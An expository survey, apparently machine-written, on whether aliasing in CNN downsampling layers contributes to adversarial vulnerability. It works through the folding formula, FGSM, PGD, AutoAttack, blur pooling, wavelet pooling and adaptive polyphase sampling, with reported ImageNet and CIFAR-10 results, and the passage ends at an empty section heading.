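# Aliasing in Network Downsampling as a Source of Adversarial Vulnerability

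## Downsampling, aliasing and adversarial attacks explained

Aliasing is a distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a signal's finest detail. That detail reappears as a coarser pattern that the signal never contained, which is why a wagon wheel on film can seem to turn backwards. Convolutional neural networks, long the dominant kind of program for recognising images, repeatedly shrink their internal maps of an image by keeping some samples and discarding the rest. Most of them cause aliasing because they do not first remove the detail that the smaller map cannot hold.

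The same networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that these attacks succeed partly because of aliasing. Another group had the same idea shortly before. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023, but the layers they examined remain in use. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes modern networks, both convolutional and transformer, as stacks of processing blocks and downsampling layers, and the downsampling layers are still mostly strided convolutions or pooling.

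### How a network shrinks its maps

A layer of a convolutional network outputs a set of feature maps, one grid of numbers per channel. To compute one number, the layer places a small grid of weights (often three by three) over its input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and adds the results. Then it slides the weights along and repeats. The step between positions is the stride. With stride 1, the output is about as large as the input. With stride 2, the weights skip every other position in each direction, so the output has half the height and width. Networks downsample this way to let later layers relate distant parts of the image and to save computation.

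A stride of 2 gives exactly the same numbers as a stride of 1 followed by throwing away every second row and column. In one dimension, with input x and weights w, the output is

y[n] = Σ x[l] · w[2n − l],

which is the ordinary convolution read off at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, start from this identity and conclude that a stride inherently introduces aliasing. On an image, three of every four computed values go unused.

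Max pooling, the other common way to shrink a map, keeps the largest value in each small window. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) points out that it too can be split into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. In the paper's example, max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one sample, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Both outputs come from the same dense row of maxima, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the shift determines whether the even or the odd positions are kept.

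Besides the discarding step, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba list the maximum operation itself and the ReLU (the function that sets negative values to zero between layers) as sources of aliasing, because both can create fine detail that was not in their input. Convolutions with stride 1 cannot do this. Most of the experiments concern the discarding step, which is the simplest place for a designer to intervene.

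### The folding formula

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) makes it possible to say exactly where the lost detail goes. It rewrites a row of N samples as a sum of waves:

X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

X[k] gives the strength and position of the wave that completes k cycles across the row. X[0] is the sum of all samples, which is N times the average brightness. Indices above N/2 duplicate slower waves running the other way, so the fastest wave the row can represent is k = N/2, which flips sign at every sample.

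According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal uniquely if it contains no frequency at or above half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist frequency. For a grid with one sample per pixel, this is half a cycle per pixel. A stride of 2 lowers it to a quarter of a cycle per original pixel, so the downsampled grid can no longer represent frequencies between a quarter and half a cycle per original pixel.

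To see what becomes of them, let y[m] = x[2m] be the row of kept samples. The factor ½(1 + (−1)^n) equals 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd, so multiplying by it selects the kept samples without changing the range of the sum:

Y[k] = Σ x[n] · ½(1 + (−1)^n) · e^(−2πikn/N).

Now (−1)^n is itself a wave, the one at index N/2. Multiplying by it moves every entry of the spectrum by N/2 places, and the sum becomes

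Y[k] = ½(X[k] + X[k + N/2]).

Each frequency of the small row is therefore the average of two frequencies of the large one, and nothing in Y tells them apart. With eight samples, a wave of three cycles lands on the same entries as a wave of one cycle. Signal engineers call this folding. Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves the general version, in which keeping every L-th sample averages L entries. (Papers that build a factor of 1/N into the transform have a different constant in front.)

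If the discarding step keeps the odd samples instead, the selecting factor is ½(1 − (−1)^n). The result is ½(X[k] − X[k + N/2]), apart from a phase factor that accounts for the shifted starting point. The folded term changes sign, which is why a shift of one sample can change the result so much.

An image has two directions, and each one folds. For a map of M by N samples and a stride of 2 in both directions:

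Y[k, l] = ¼(X[k, l] + X[k + M/2, l] + X[k, l + N/2] + X[k + M/2, l + N/2]).

Only the first term belongs there. The other three bring in fine horizontal stripes, fine vertical stripes and checkerboard-like patterns, and together they cover three quarters of the frequencies in the original map. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any stride d and states that avoiding the false terms requires the map to contain almost nothing above the new Nyquist frequency before downsampling. In the paper's X-ray classifiers, violations of that condition show up as a visible grid in the maps used to explain each diagnosis.

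### Eight samples of grey

Suppose a row of eight samples all have the value 0.5, which is mid-grey on a scale from 0 to 1. We then add a pattern that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255, a change of eight levels on the usual 256-level scale of a digital image. The samples become 0.5314, 0.4686, 0.5314, 0.4686 and so on, but their average is still 0.5.

Stride 2 keeps the samples at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, which are all 0.5314. The alternation has become a uniform brightening, and the output is indistinguishable from that of a uniformly brightened input. If the input shifts by one sample before the same downsampling, the four remaining samples are all 0.4686, a uniform darkening.

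The folding formula gives the same result. The grey contributes X[0] = 8 × 0.5 = 4, the alternation contributes X[4] = 8 × 8/255 ≈ 0.251, and every other entry is zero. So Y[0] = ½(4 + 0.251) ≈ 2.125, and dividing by the four samples gives an average of 0.5314. After the shift, X[4] is −0.251 and the average is 0.4686. A light blur before discarding samples would have cancelled the alternation.

Folding has moved the pattern here from the finest frequency to the coarsest, but its amplitude is still 8/255. Any growth has to come from the weights. Suppose the layer subtracts each sample's left-hand neighbour from it, as a simple edge detector does. On plain grey it outputs zero everywhere. On the alternating row it outputs +16/255 and −16/255 in turn, which doubles the amplitude. Stride 2 then keeps only the +16/255 values, so the output steadily signals an edge at every position, although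 the row has none.

### Adversarial attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, within a budget ε, chosen so that the network gets x + δ wrong. An L∞ budget caps the change to each number in the image, |δ_i| ≤ ε. An L2 budget caps the total Euclidean length, √(Σ δ_i²) ≤ ε. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, and the usual budgets on it are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. The L∞ budget allows perturbations of much greater Euclidean length. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per number.

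Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). It computes how the network's loss L (its measure of error, given weights θ and the correct label y) responds to each input number, then moves every number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one brings the image back inside the budget:

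x_(t+1) = Clip_ε(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y))).

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. For an L2 budget, it follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) notes that the resulting perturbations are smoother and more spread out. This matters for any theory that links adversarial vulnerability to fine patterns, because a smooth perturbation has less high-frequency content for downsampling to alias.

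Both attacks depend on a useful gradient. A network can lack one without being any safer, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every coordinate, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any predictions, and the network proved much less robust than it had appeared.

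Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. They ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robustness than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A gain that appears only under FGSM or a few steps of PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness, which affects how strongly several of the aliasing experiments support their conclusions.

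Researchers report each network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

The most reliable way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a problem with two layers:

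min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the worst perturbation of each training image, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) estimate in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that this procedure typically makes training take seven to fifteen times as long. Generating the training attacks with one-step FGSM takes less computation, but the model can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

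Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget of 8/255 average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust of them has 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. Any robustness gained from better downsampling has to be judged against these figures.

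### What aliasing could add for an attacker

Adversarial examples can occur without aliasing. Goodfellow and colleagues explained them as the result of many small changes adding up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a budget of 8/255, thousands of invisible changes add up to a large shift of about 96m. To demonstrate this, they attacked a shallow softmax classifier, essentially one layer of weighted sums with no downsampling, on the MNIST handwritten digits. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate to 99.9%. Aliasing can therefore be at most one contributor among several, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write only that attacks exploit it in part.

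How much aliasing might help an attacker depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose the first operation on an image is downsampling with stride 2, and an attacker wants to raise every kept sample by some amount c. Only a quarter of the pixels survive, so the attacker can change just those, with a perturbation half the Euclidean length of a uniform brightening by c. This helps under an L2 budget but not under an L∞ budget, where both perturbations have size c. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can gain only where the weights pass fine patterns and suppress coarse ones, as the edge detector above does.

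Haider and colleagues generalize this reasoning to linear layers with one-dimensional weights, showing that the energy of a layer's output lies between A and B times the energy of its input. Both bounds start from the layer's plain frequency response, with the aliasing terms added to get B and subtracted to get A. For bare downsampling by 2, the response and the aliasing term are both ½, so the output may hold anything from none of the input's energy to all of it. The bounds are equal only if the response is flat and the aliasing terms are zero. A wide gap means that some perturbations pass through far more strongly than others of equal energy, which an attacker could exploit. This does not show that a trained network, with many layers and nonlinear steps between them, is vulnerable in the same way.

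### Three claims to test

The hypothesis is easier to assess as three claims, since each can hold while the next one fails.

Trained networks alias, but how much they do so has to be measured. The stride makes folding possible, but its extent depends on how much fine detail reaches the step that discards values, and a network could learn weights that smooth its maps before that step. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* uses a simple measure called the aliasing ratio, which is the share of a map's spectral power that lies above the new Nyquist frequency. The ratio is only 0.4% for the grey row with its alternating pattern, so a small ratio does not rule out a folded attack.

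Finding that vulnerable networks alias more than robust ones is not enough to show that attacks gain from aliasing. Adversarial training might produce both robustness and smoother feature maps without either causing the other. Better evidence would show that a perturbation does its damage through the aliased frequency components, or that it does less damage when those components are absent and everything else stays the same.

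The claim with practical consequences is that removing aliasing makes attacks less successful at similar clean accuracy. It is also the hardest claim to test fairly. A blur strong enough to prevent aliasing also weakens frequencies that the smaller feature map could have represented, so a network may be more robust because it lost that detail, not because aliasing was removed. Comparing networks at similar clean accuracy partly controls for this. The attack must also be strong, because a new pooling layer that only makes gradients less useful to the attacker would appear robust under FGSM but fail under AutoAttack.

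## Blurring before downsampling: the 2019 blur-pooling experiment

According to the folding formula, moving an image by one pixel can change a downsampling layer's output, because some of the aliased terms switch sign. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss measured how often such a shift changes a trained network's prediction. They were studying generalization, not attacks, but their finding prompted Zhang to try putting the missing low-pass filter back into standard networks in 2019.

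### Predictions that change after a one-pixel shift

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes. In their "crop" test, they cut a random square out of a photograph, resized it to the 224 by 224 pixels that most of the networks expect, then repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. In another test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, pasted it onto a black background and moved it by one pixel. One variant of this test filled in the background, and another enlarged the pasted photograph by one pixel instead of moving it. People cannot see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs.

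The three PyTorch networks changed their top prediction in 6% to 7% of the crop pairs and 18% to 20% of the black-background pairs. The Keras version of ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, did worse, at 14% and 29%. These rates come from arbitrary, harmless shifts, whereas an adversarial attack would search for a harmful one.

If a network has no downsampling (every stride is 1) and averages its last feature maps over all positions, shifting the object shifts the maps but does not change the averages. A stride of 2 limits this guarantee to even shifts, and strides in successive layers multiply. InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, shrinks its maps by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 shifts. To check this explanation, Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without downsampling on CIFAR-10. Its predictions did not change under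 shifts, and its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a version with downsampling.

These networks had all been trained on random crops, which shift the image, but the stability they learned covered only images like those in the training set, where photographers tend to centre their subjects. The rate of changed predictions was near zero for test images with close counterparts in the training set, but approached 30% for the least typical images, even in the crop test. The strides were identical in both cases, so shift sensitivity is an imperfect measure of aliasing. A network can alias heavily and still give stable predictions on familiar images.

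### Where Zhang put the blur

Signal engineers prevent aliasing by applying a low-pass filter before they discard samples. Some early networks did this crudely with average pooling, but designers moved to max pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang pointed out that a network can use both max pooling and a low-pass filter, because max pooling first takes the maximum and then discards samples, and a blur fits between those two steps.

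The same idea works for the other downsampling layers. A stride-2 convolution becomes a stride-1 convolution, followed by the ReLU, the blur and the discarding step. Average pooling already contains a blur with equal weights, and Zhang replaced it with a stronger one. In code, the blur and the discarding step form a single operation, which Zhang called BlurPool.

The blur weights come from the rows of Pascal's triangle, such as 1, 2, 1 or 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, divided by their sum. For a two-dimensional map, the layer applies them along both the rows and the columns. The weights stay fixed during training. Ordinary training does not directly reward a network for avoiding aliasing, and when Zhang let a CIFAR-10 network adjust its five-weight filters, its accuracy held, but the share of shifted image pairs on which it gave the same answer fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

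Zhang's example signal, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, shows what the blur achieves. From its dense row of maxima, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ordinary max pooling keeps 0, 1, 0, 1 or, after a shift, 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring the dense row with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ (and treating the row as a loop) gives

0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

The even positions now hold 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the odd positions hold 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The largest difference between corresponding values has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, and both outputs average 0.75.

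The Fourier transform shows the source of the remaining difference. The dense row has the entries X[0] = 6, X[2] = −2, X[4] = −2 and X[6] = −2, with zeros elsewhere. Without the blur, X[4], the finest wave, folds onto X[0], which is why the averages of the two outputs were 0.5 and 1. The blur removes X[4] completely, so both averages become 0.75. But it only halves X[2] and X[6], which represent a wave exactly at the new Nyquist frequency. That wave makes one output alternate between 0.5 and 1 and vanishes from the other.

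### What a short filter leaves behind

A binomial filter with m weights multiplies the amplitude of a wave of f cycles per pixel by cos(πf) raised to the power m − 1. With a stride of 2, the new Nyquist frequency is 0.25 cycles per original pixel, and a wave at 0.375 aliases to 0.125. The table gives the share of each wave's amplitude that remains after the blur.

| Weights | At 0.125 (should survive) | At 0.25 (new Nyquist frequency) | At 0.375 (folds onto 0.125) |
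|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 92% | 71% | 38% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 | 62% | 13% | 0.3% |

Longer filters suppress more aliasing, but they also weaken detail that the smaller map could have represented. In two dimensions the losses multiply, so the five-weight filter passes only 53% of a pattern with a frequency of 0.125 in both directions, even though that pattern is well within the smaller map's range.

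An ideal filter would pass everything below the new Nyquist frequency and nothing above it. Such a filter needs as many weights as the map has samples, according to *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021). A filter with m weights can cancel at most m − 1 frequencies exactly, so a short one cannot remove a whole band. Binomial filters cancel only the highest frequency, 0.5 cycles per sample. Whatever its length, a binomial filter attenuates frequencies just above and just below 0.25 cycles per sample almost equally, so some aliasing always remains unless the map contains nothing at those frequencies.

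The loss of detail is most obvious when a network produces an image. Zhang also added the blur to a network that draws building facades from label maps. The three-weight filter preserved the facades' quality and made them change less when the input shifted, but the longer filters made them visibly too smooth.

### ImageNet accuracy and shift consistency

Zhang retrained standard ImageNet classifiers with each filter and compared them with the published versions. Shift consistency was the share of cases in which a network gave the same answer for two random shifts of one image. These are the results for the five-weight filter:

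| Network | Accuracy, original → blurred (%) | Shift consistency, original → blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 56.6 | 78.2 → 82.5 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 → 72.3 | 88.5 → 90.2 |
| ResNet18 | 69.7 → 71.4 | 85.1 → 88.3 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2 → 77.0 | 89.2 → 91.3 |
| ResNet101 | 77.4 → 77.9 | 89.8 → 91.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 88.8 → 90.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 → 72.5 | 86.5 → 87.8 |

Consistency improved in every case, as the theory predicts. In ResNet50, the share of inconsistent pairs fell by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.7%. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet50 to ResNet101, raised consistency by only 0.6 percentage points.

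The gain in accuracy surprised Zhang, since a blur removes information. The gain is small but probably real. ResNet50 improved by 0.9 points, while accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points when Vasconcelos and colleagues trained the same architecture repeatedly. Zhang interpreted the blur as a regularizer, which discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. When a VGG network trained without shifted images, the seven-weight filter raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and also improved accuracy. When it trained with shifted images, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted test images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

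Some aliasing remained in the modified networks because Zhang left the first strided convolution of the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models unblurred. Running that layer at stride 1 on the full-size image takes a lot of computation. Blurring elsewhere increased running time modestly, by 12.3% for the largest filter in the CIFAR-10 network.

### Corrupted images, but no adversarial perturbations

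Zhang also tested the modified ResNet50 on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and compression. The five-weight filter lowered the average error from 60.6% to 58.1%. Some of the larger improvements were on fine-grained damage, with error falling from 68.7% to 64.3% under Gaussian noise and from 55.2% to 50.8% under pixelation. Error under motion blur rose slightly. On short clips of gradually changing images, the modified network's prediction changed between consecutive frames 6.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the original network.

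Zhang did not test the networks against FGSM, PGD or any other attack that alters pixel values, and listed robustness to adversarial examples among directions for future work. The only adversary in the paper shifts the image. With a limit of two pixels in each direction, it can choose the worst of 25 positions, and at the largest limit it can choose from all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image. Longer filters made networks more resistant to these shifts. A network with the seven-weight filter, trained without shifted images, resisted them better than an ordinary network trained with shifted images.

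The noise results only weakly support the hypothesis that aliasing makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Random noise spreads over all frequencies, so a blur averages much of it away. But an attacker who knows the network can concentrate the whole perturbation in frequencies that the blur lets through. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues later found that blur pooling did not prevent robustness from collapsing during one-step adversarial training.

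### Why blurred networks still react to shifts

In the journal version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks and found a fairly small improvement. When they pasted a shrunken photograph onto a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. In the crop test, the rate for the least typical images reached 20%.

Imperfect filters are one possible reason, but Azulay and Weiss blame mainly the nonlinear steps that follow. In their example, a row of seven samples contains a single 1, either in the fourth position or, after a shift, in the third. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 (left undivided to keep whole numbers) gives

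0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0.

Keeping every second sample leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so a network that averaged its maps at this point would give the same output for both. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each sample and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the shift now affects the average.

The ReLU has created detail too fine for the small grid, and this detail aliases immediately, even though no more samples are discarded. Azulay and Weiss show that the same thing happens after an ideal low-pass filter. Blurring before each downsampling step therefore cannot guarantee a shift-invariant network. Whether the ReLU does damage depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds.

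### Separating aliasing from side effects

Blur pooling changes more than the discarding step. Zhang measured the convolution weights of the modified CIFAR-10 network and found them smoother throughout than those of the original. The blur also enlarges each later unit's receptive field, the area of the image it draws on, and smooths the output of the ReLU. Any of these changes might account for the better accuracy.

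Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that fine detail does no harm until the next downsampling step, so a blur filter belongs only immediately before that step, and only where the network cannot learn its own blur. The first convolution of ResNet50 can learn one because its seven-by-seven weights are enough to form a low-pass filter. The weak point is the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past several layers and add it to their output. Where the feature maps shrink, the skip connection shrinks its copy with a one-by-one convolution of stride 2, which cannot blur because a single weight scales all frequencies equally.

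ResNet50 was trained with a three-weight blur at different locations, with three runs for each. The unmodified network reached 76.49% accuracy on ImageNet. A control version blurred and downsampled before the convolution instead of after it, which enlarges the receptive field.

| Location of the blur | Accuracy, blur after the convolution (%) | Accuracy, enlarged receptive field (%) |
|---|---|---|
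| Strided skip connections | 77.15 | not tested |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88 | 76.64 |
| Max pooling | 76.56 | 74.88 |
| First convolution | 76.10 | 75.27 |
| All layers | 73.91 | 73.06 |

The pattern fits their reasoning. The largest gain came from blurring at the skip connections, while blurring the first convolution lowered accuracy. Blurring all layers lowered it much further, so smoothing alone does not explain the gain. A larger receptive field does not explain it either, because the control that enlarged the field did worse at every location where they tried it. However, they did not run that control on the skip connections, where it would have mattered most. Combining the blurs at every strided layer except the first convolution gave 77.47% accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, whose downsampling paths contain three-by-three filters that can learn to blur, gained at most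 0.25 points.

In another test, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed one of 16 frequency bands at a time from the test images. The filtered network beat the original whichever band was missing, so its advantage did not come simply from ignoring fine detail.

Their results on corrupted images call for more caution, because much of the apparent improvement over the published ResNet50 may come from the training procedure. On ImageNet-C, where scores are relative to AlexNet's errors and lower is better, they report 70.0 for their network, 73.4 for Zhang's and 76.7 for the published ResNet50. Their own unfiltered ResNet50, trained for twice as long as the published one, scored 71.2.

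### Adaptive blur and wavelets

A fixed filter blurs smooth areas and busy textures equally. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with an adaptive blur. A small convolutional layer predicts filter weights from the feature maps, separately for each position and each of eight groups of channels. The weights must be positive and add up to one. With three-by-three filters, the adaptive blur raised ResNet101's ImageNet accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0% and its shift consistency from 90.6% to 91.8%. A fixed blur of the same size reached 78.4% and 91.6%. With five-by-five filters, the fixed blur no longer improved accuracy, while the adaptive blur kept most of its gain.

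The adaptive blur increased the running time from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds per image. It also does not guarantee protection against aliasing, because a filter with a weight of one in the centre and zeros elsewhere satisfies the constraints and blurs nothing. Because the weights depend on the input, an attacker could in principle perturb the image to weaken the blur. Zou and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

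Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, replaced the downsampling layers with a wavelet transform. The transform splits a map into four maps of half the height and width, one holding the coarse structure and three holding fine detail in different directions. The networks keep only the coarse map. With the simplest wavelet, Haar, each value of the coarse map is half the sum of a two-by-two block, which is average pooling multiplied by two. This corresponds to the two-weight filter, the leakiest in the table of filters above. Restoring the original map exactly requires all four maps, because the three detail maps cancel the aliasing in the coarse one. Dropping them leaves that aliasing in place.

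The Haar version of ResNet18 improved accuracy from 69.8% to 71.5% and shift consistency from 85.1% to 86.4%. The best of the other wavelets reached a consistency of 87.7%, still below the 88.3% of Zhang's five-weight blur. The longest wavelet filter, with 12 weights, lowered both accuracy and consistency, although longer filters of this family cut off high frequencies more sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the filter's asymmetry. On the noisy part of ImageNet-C, the best wavelet reduced ResNet18's relative error from 89.0 to 80.4. Even the longest filter reduced this error somewhat, despite lowering consistency.

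Li and colleagues tested only random noise and other corruptions. A follow-up paper, *WaveCNet* (2021), also tested six adversarial attacks, and its results suggest some gain in robustness.

### Shifts in more recent networks

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, also downsample. A standard one cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of one patch width. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested two sizes of XCiT, a transformer that uses several strided convolutions instead of one large step. They shifted ImageNet pictures by a random whole number of pixels, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. The smaller model kept its prediction for 83.7% of the images and the larger one for 91.4%. These rates are similar to those of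 Zhang's 2019 networks, although the two tests apply shifts differently.

An adversary choosing the worst shift from a fixed grid reduced the larger model's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%. Michaeli and Soudry then removed aliasing much more thoroughly than blur pooling does. Their version cuts off high frequencies in the Fourier transform before each downsampling step. It also enlarges the maps before every nonlinear function and filters them afterwards, which addresses the problem that Azulay and Weiss found in the ReLU. These changes, together with an attention mechanism suited to shifts, raised the larger model's consistency to 99.5%. Its accuracy was 81.8% on unshifted images and 81.3% under the worst shift, but it required more computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes another method, which achieves exact invariance to shifts by whole pixels without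 any blur.

Shifts that wrap around the image's edges are easier to handle than real camera shifts, which bring new content into view. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss simulated small camera movements and found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Models designed to withstand wrap-around shifts still failed on 11% of images when the one-pixel shift was realistic. Michaeli and Soudry report that their transformer withstands realistic shifts better than similar models.

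## Why shift invariance is not adversarial robustness

Absence of aliasing, shift invariance and adversarial robustness are different properties, although Michaeli and Soudry made their transformer almost insensitive to shifts by removing aliasing. Aliasing concerns what a network's layers do to high frequencies, invariance concerns how the network responds to shifts, and robustness concerns how it responds to the worst perturbation within a budget.

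Shift invariance alone guarantees neither accuracy nor robustness. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme example of a network that outputs zeros for every image, which is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. Networks that classify well can also be shift-invariant while their downsampling layers still alias, and an invariant network can be easier to attack than one that is not.

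### Choosing the grid instead of blurring

Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, achieves shift invariance without blurring and leaves the aliasing in place. A row's polyphase components are its even samples and its odd samples. An ordinary layer with a stride of 2 always keeps the same component, whereas APS keeps the larger one, measured for example by the sum of squares. An image has four components to choose from, one for each combination of even and odd rows and columns.

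Zhang's dense row of maxima, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, shows why this works. The even samples are 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of squares of 2, and the odd samples are 1, 1, 1, 1, with a sum of squares of 4, so APS keeps the odd ones. A shift by one sample turns the row into 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The even samples are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and the odd ones 1, 0, 1, 0, so APS keeps the even ones and the output is unchanged. In general, the output may still move by one position, but averaging over all positions at the end of the network removes this shift.

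APS makes the aliasing the same for every shift but does not reduce it. The dense row has an average of 0.75, but the APS output has an average of 1, because the finest wave, X[4] = −2, still folds onto X[0] = 6 at full strength, giving Y[0] = ½(6 + 2) = 4 on the odd grid. The energy of the even samples is proportional to Σ|X[k] + X[k + N/2]|² and that of the odd samples to Σ|X[k] − X[k + N/2]|², so by keeping the larger component, APS keeps the grid on which the false frequencies, on balance, reinforce the true ones.

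On the grey row with the alternating pattern of ±8/255, APS keeps the brighter samples wherever the row starts, so the pattern always becomes a uniform brightening. An attacker therefore no longer has to align the pattern with the sampling grid.

Because APS chooses between grids, a tiny change in its input can also make its output jump abruptly, which does not happen with an ordinary stride. In the row 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the even samples (2, 0, 0, 0) and the odd samples (1, 1, 1, 1) have equal energy. Raising the first sample by 0.01 makes APS output 2.01, 0, 0, 0, and lowering it by 0.01 makes the output 1, 1, 1, 1. A trained network may rarely come this close to a tie by chance, but an attacker could try to create one.

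*Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling* (Saha and Gokhale, 2024) compares APS with two successors. Learnable polyphase sampling (LPS) trains a small layer to choose the component, while TIPS, the paper's own method, blends all the components with learned weights. Saha and Gokhale trained a ResNet18 on ImageNet with each method, without shifted training images. They then measured consistency under circular shifts, which wrap around, and standard shifts, which leave blank pixels behind.

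| Pooling | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, circular shifts (%) | Consistency, standard shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 64.88 | 80.39 | 82.41 |
| Blur pooling, five weights | 66.85 | 87.88 | 87.43 |
| APS | 67.05 | 100.00 | 86.39 |
| LPS | 67.39 | 100.00 | 86.17 |
| TIPS | 69.02 | 100.00 | 87.42 |

APS is perfectly consistent under circular shifts by design, and Chaman and Dokmanić observed this even in untrained networks. The consistency is no longer perfect when a shift moves content out of the image, and under standard shifts APS did slightly worse than ordinary blur pooling.

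Consistency also counts matching predictions that are wrong. Saha and Gokhale therefore introduced a stricter score, fidelity, which requires both predictions to be correct. APS had a fidelity of 57.92% under standard shifts.

### Removing aliasing from the activations

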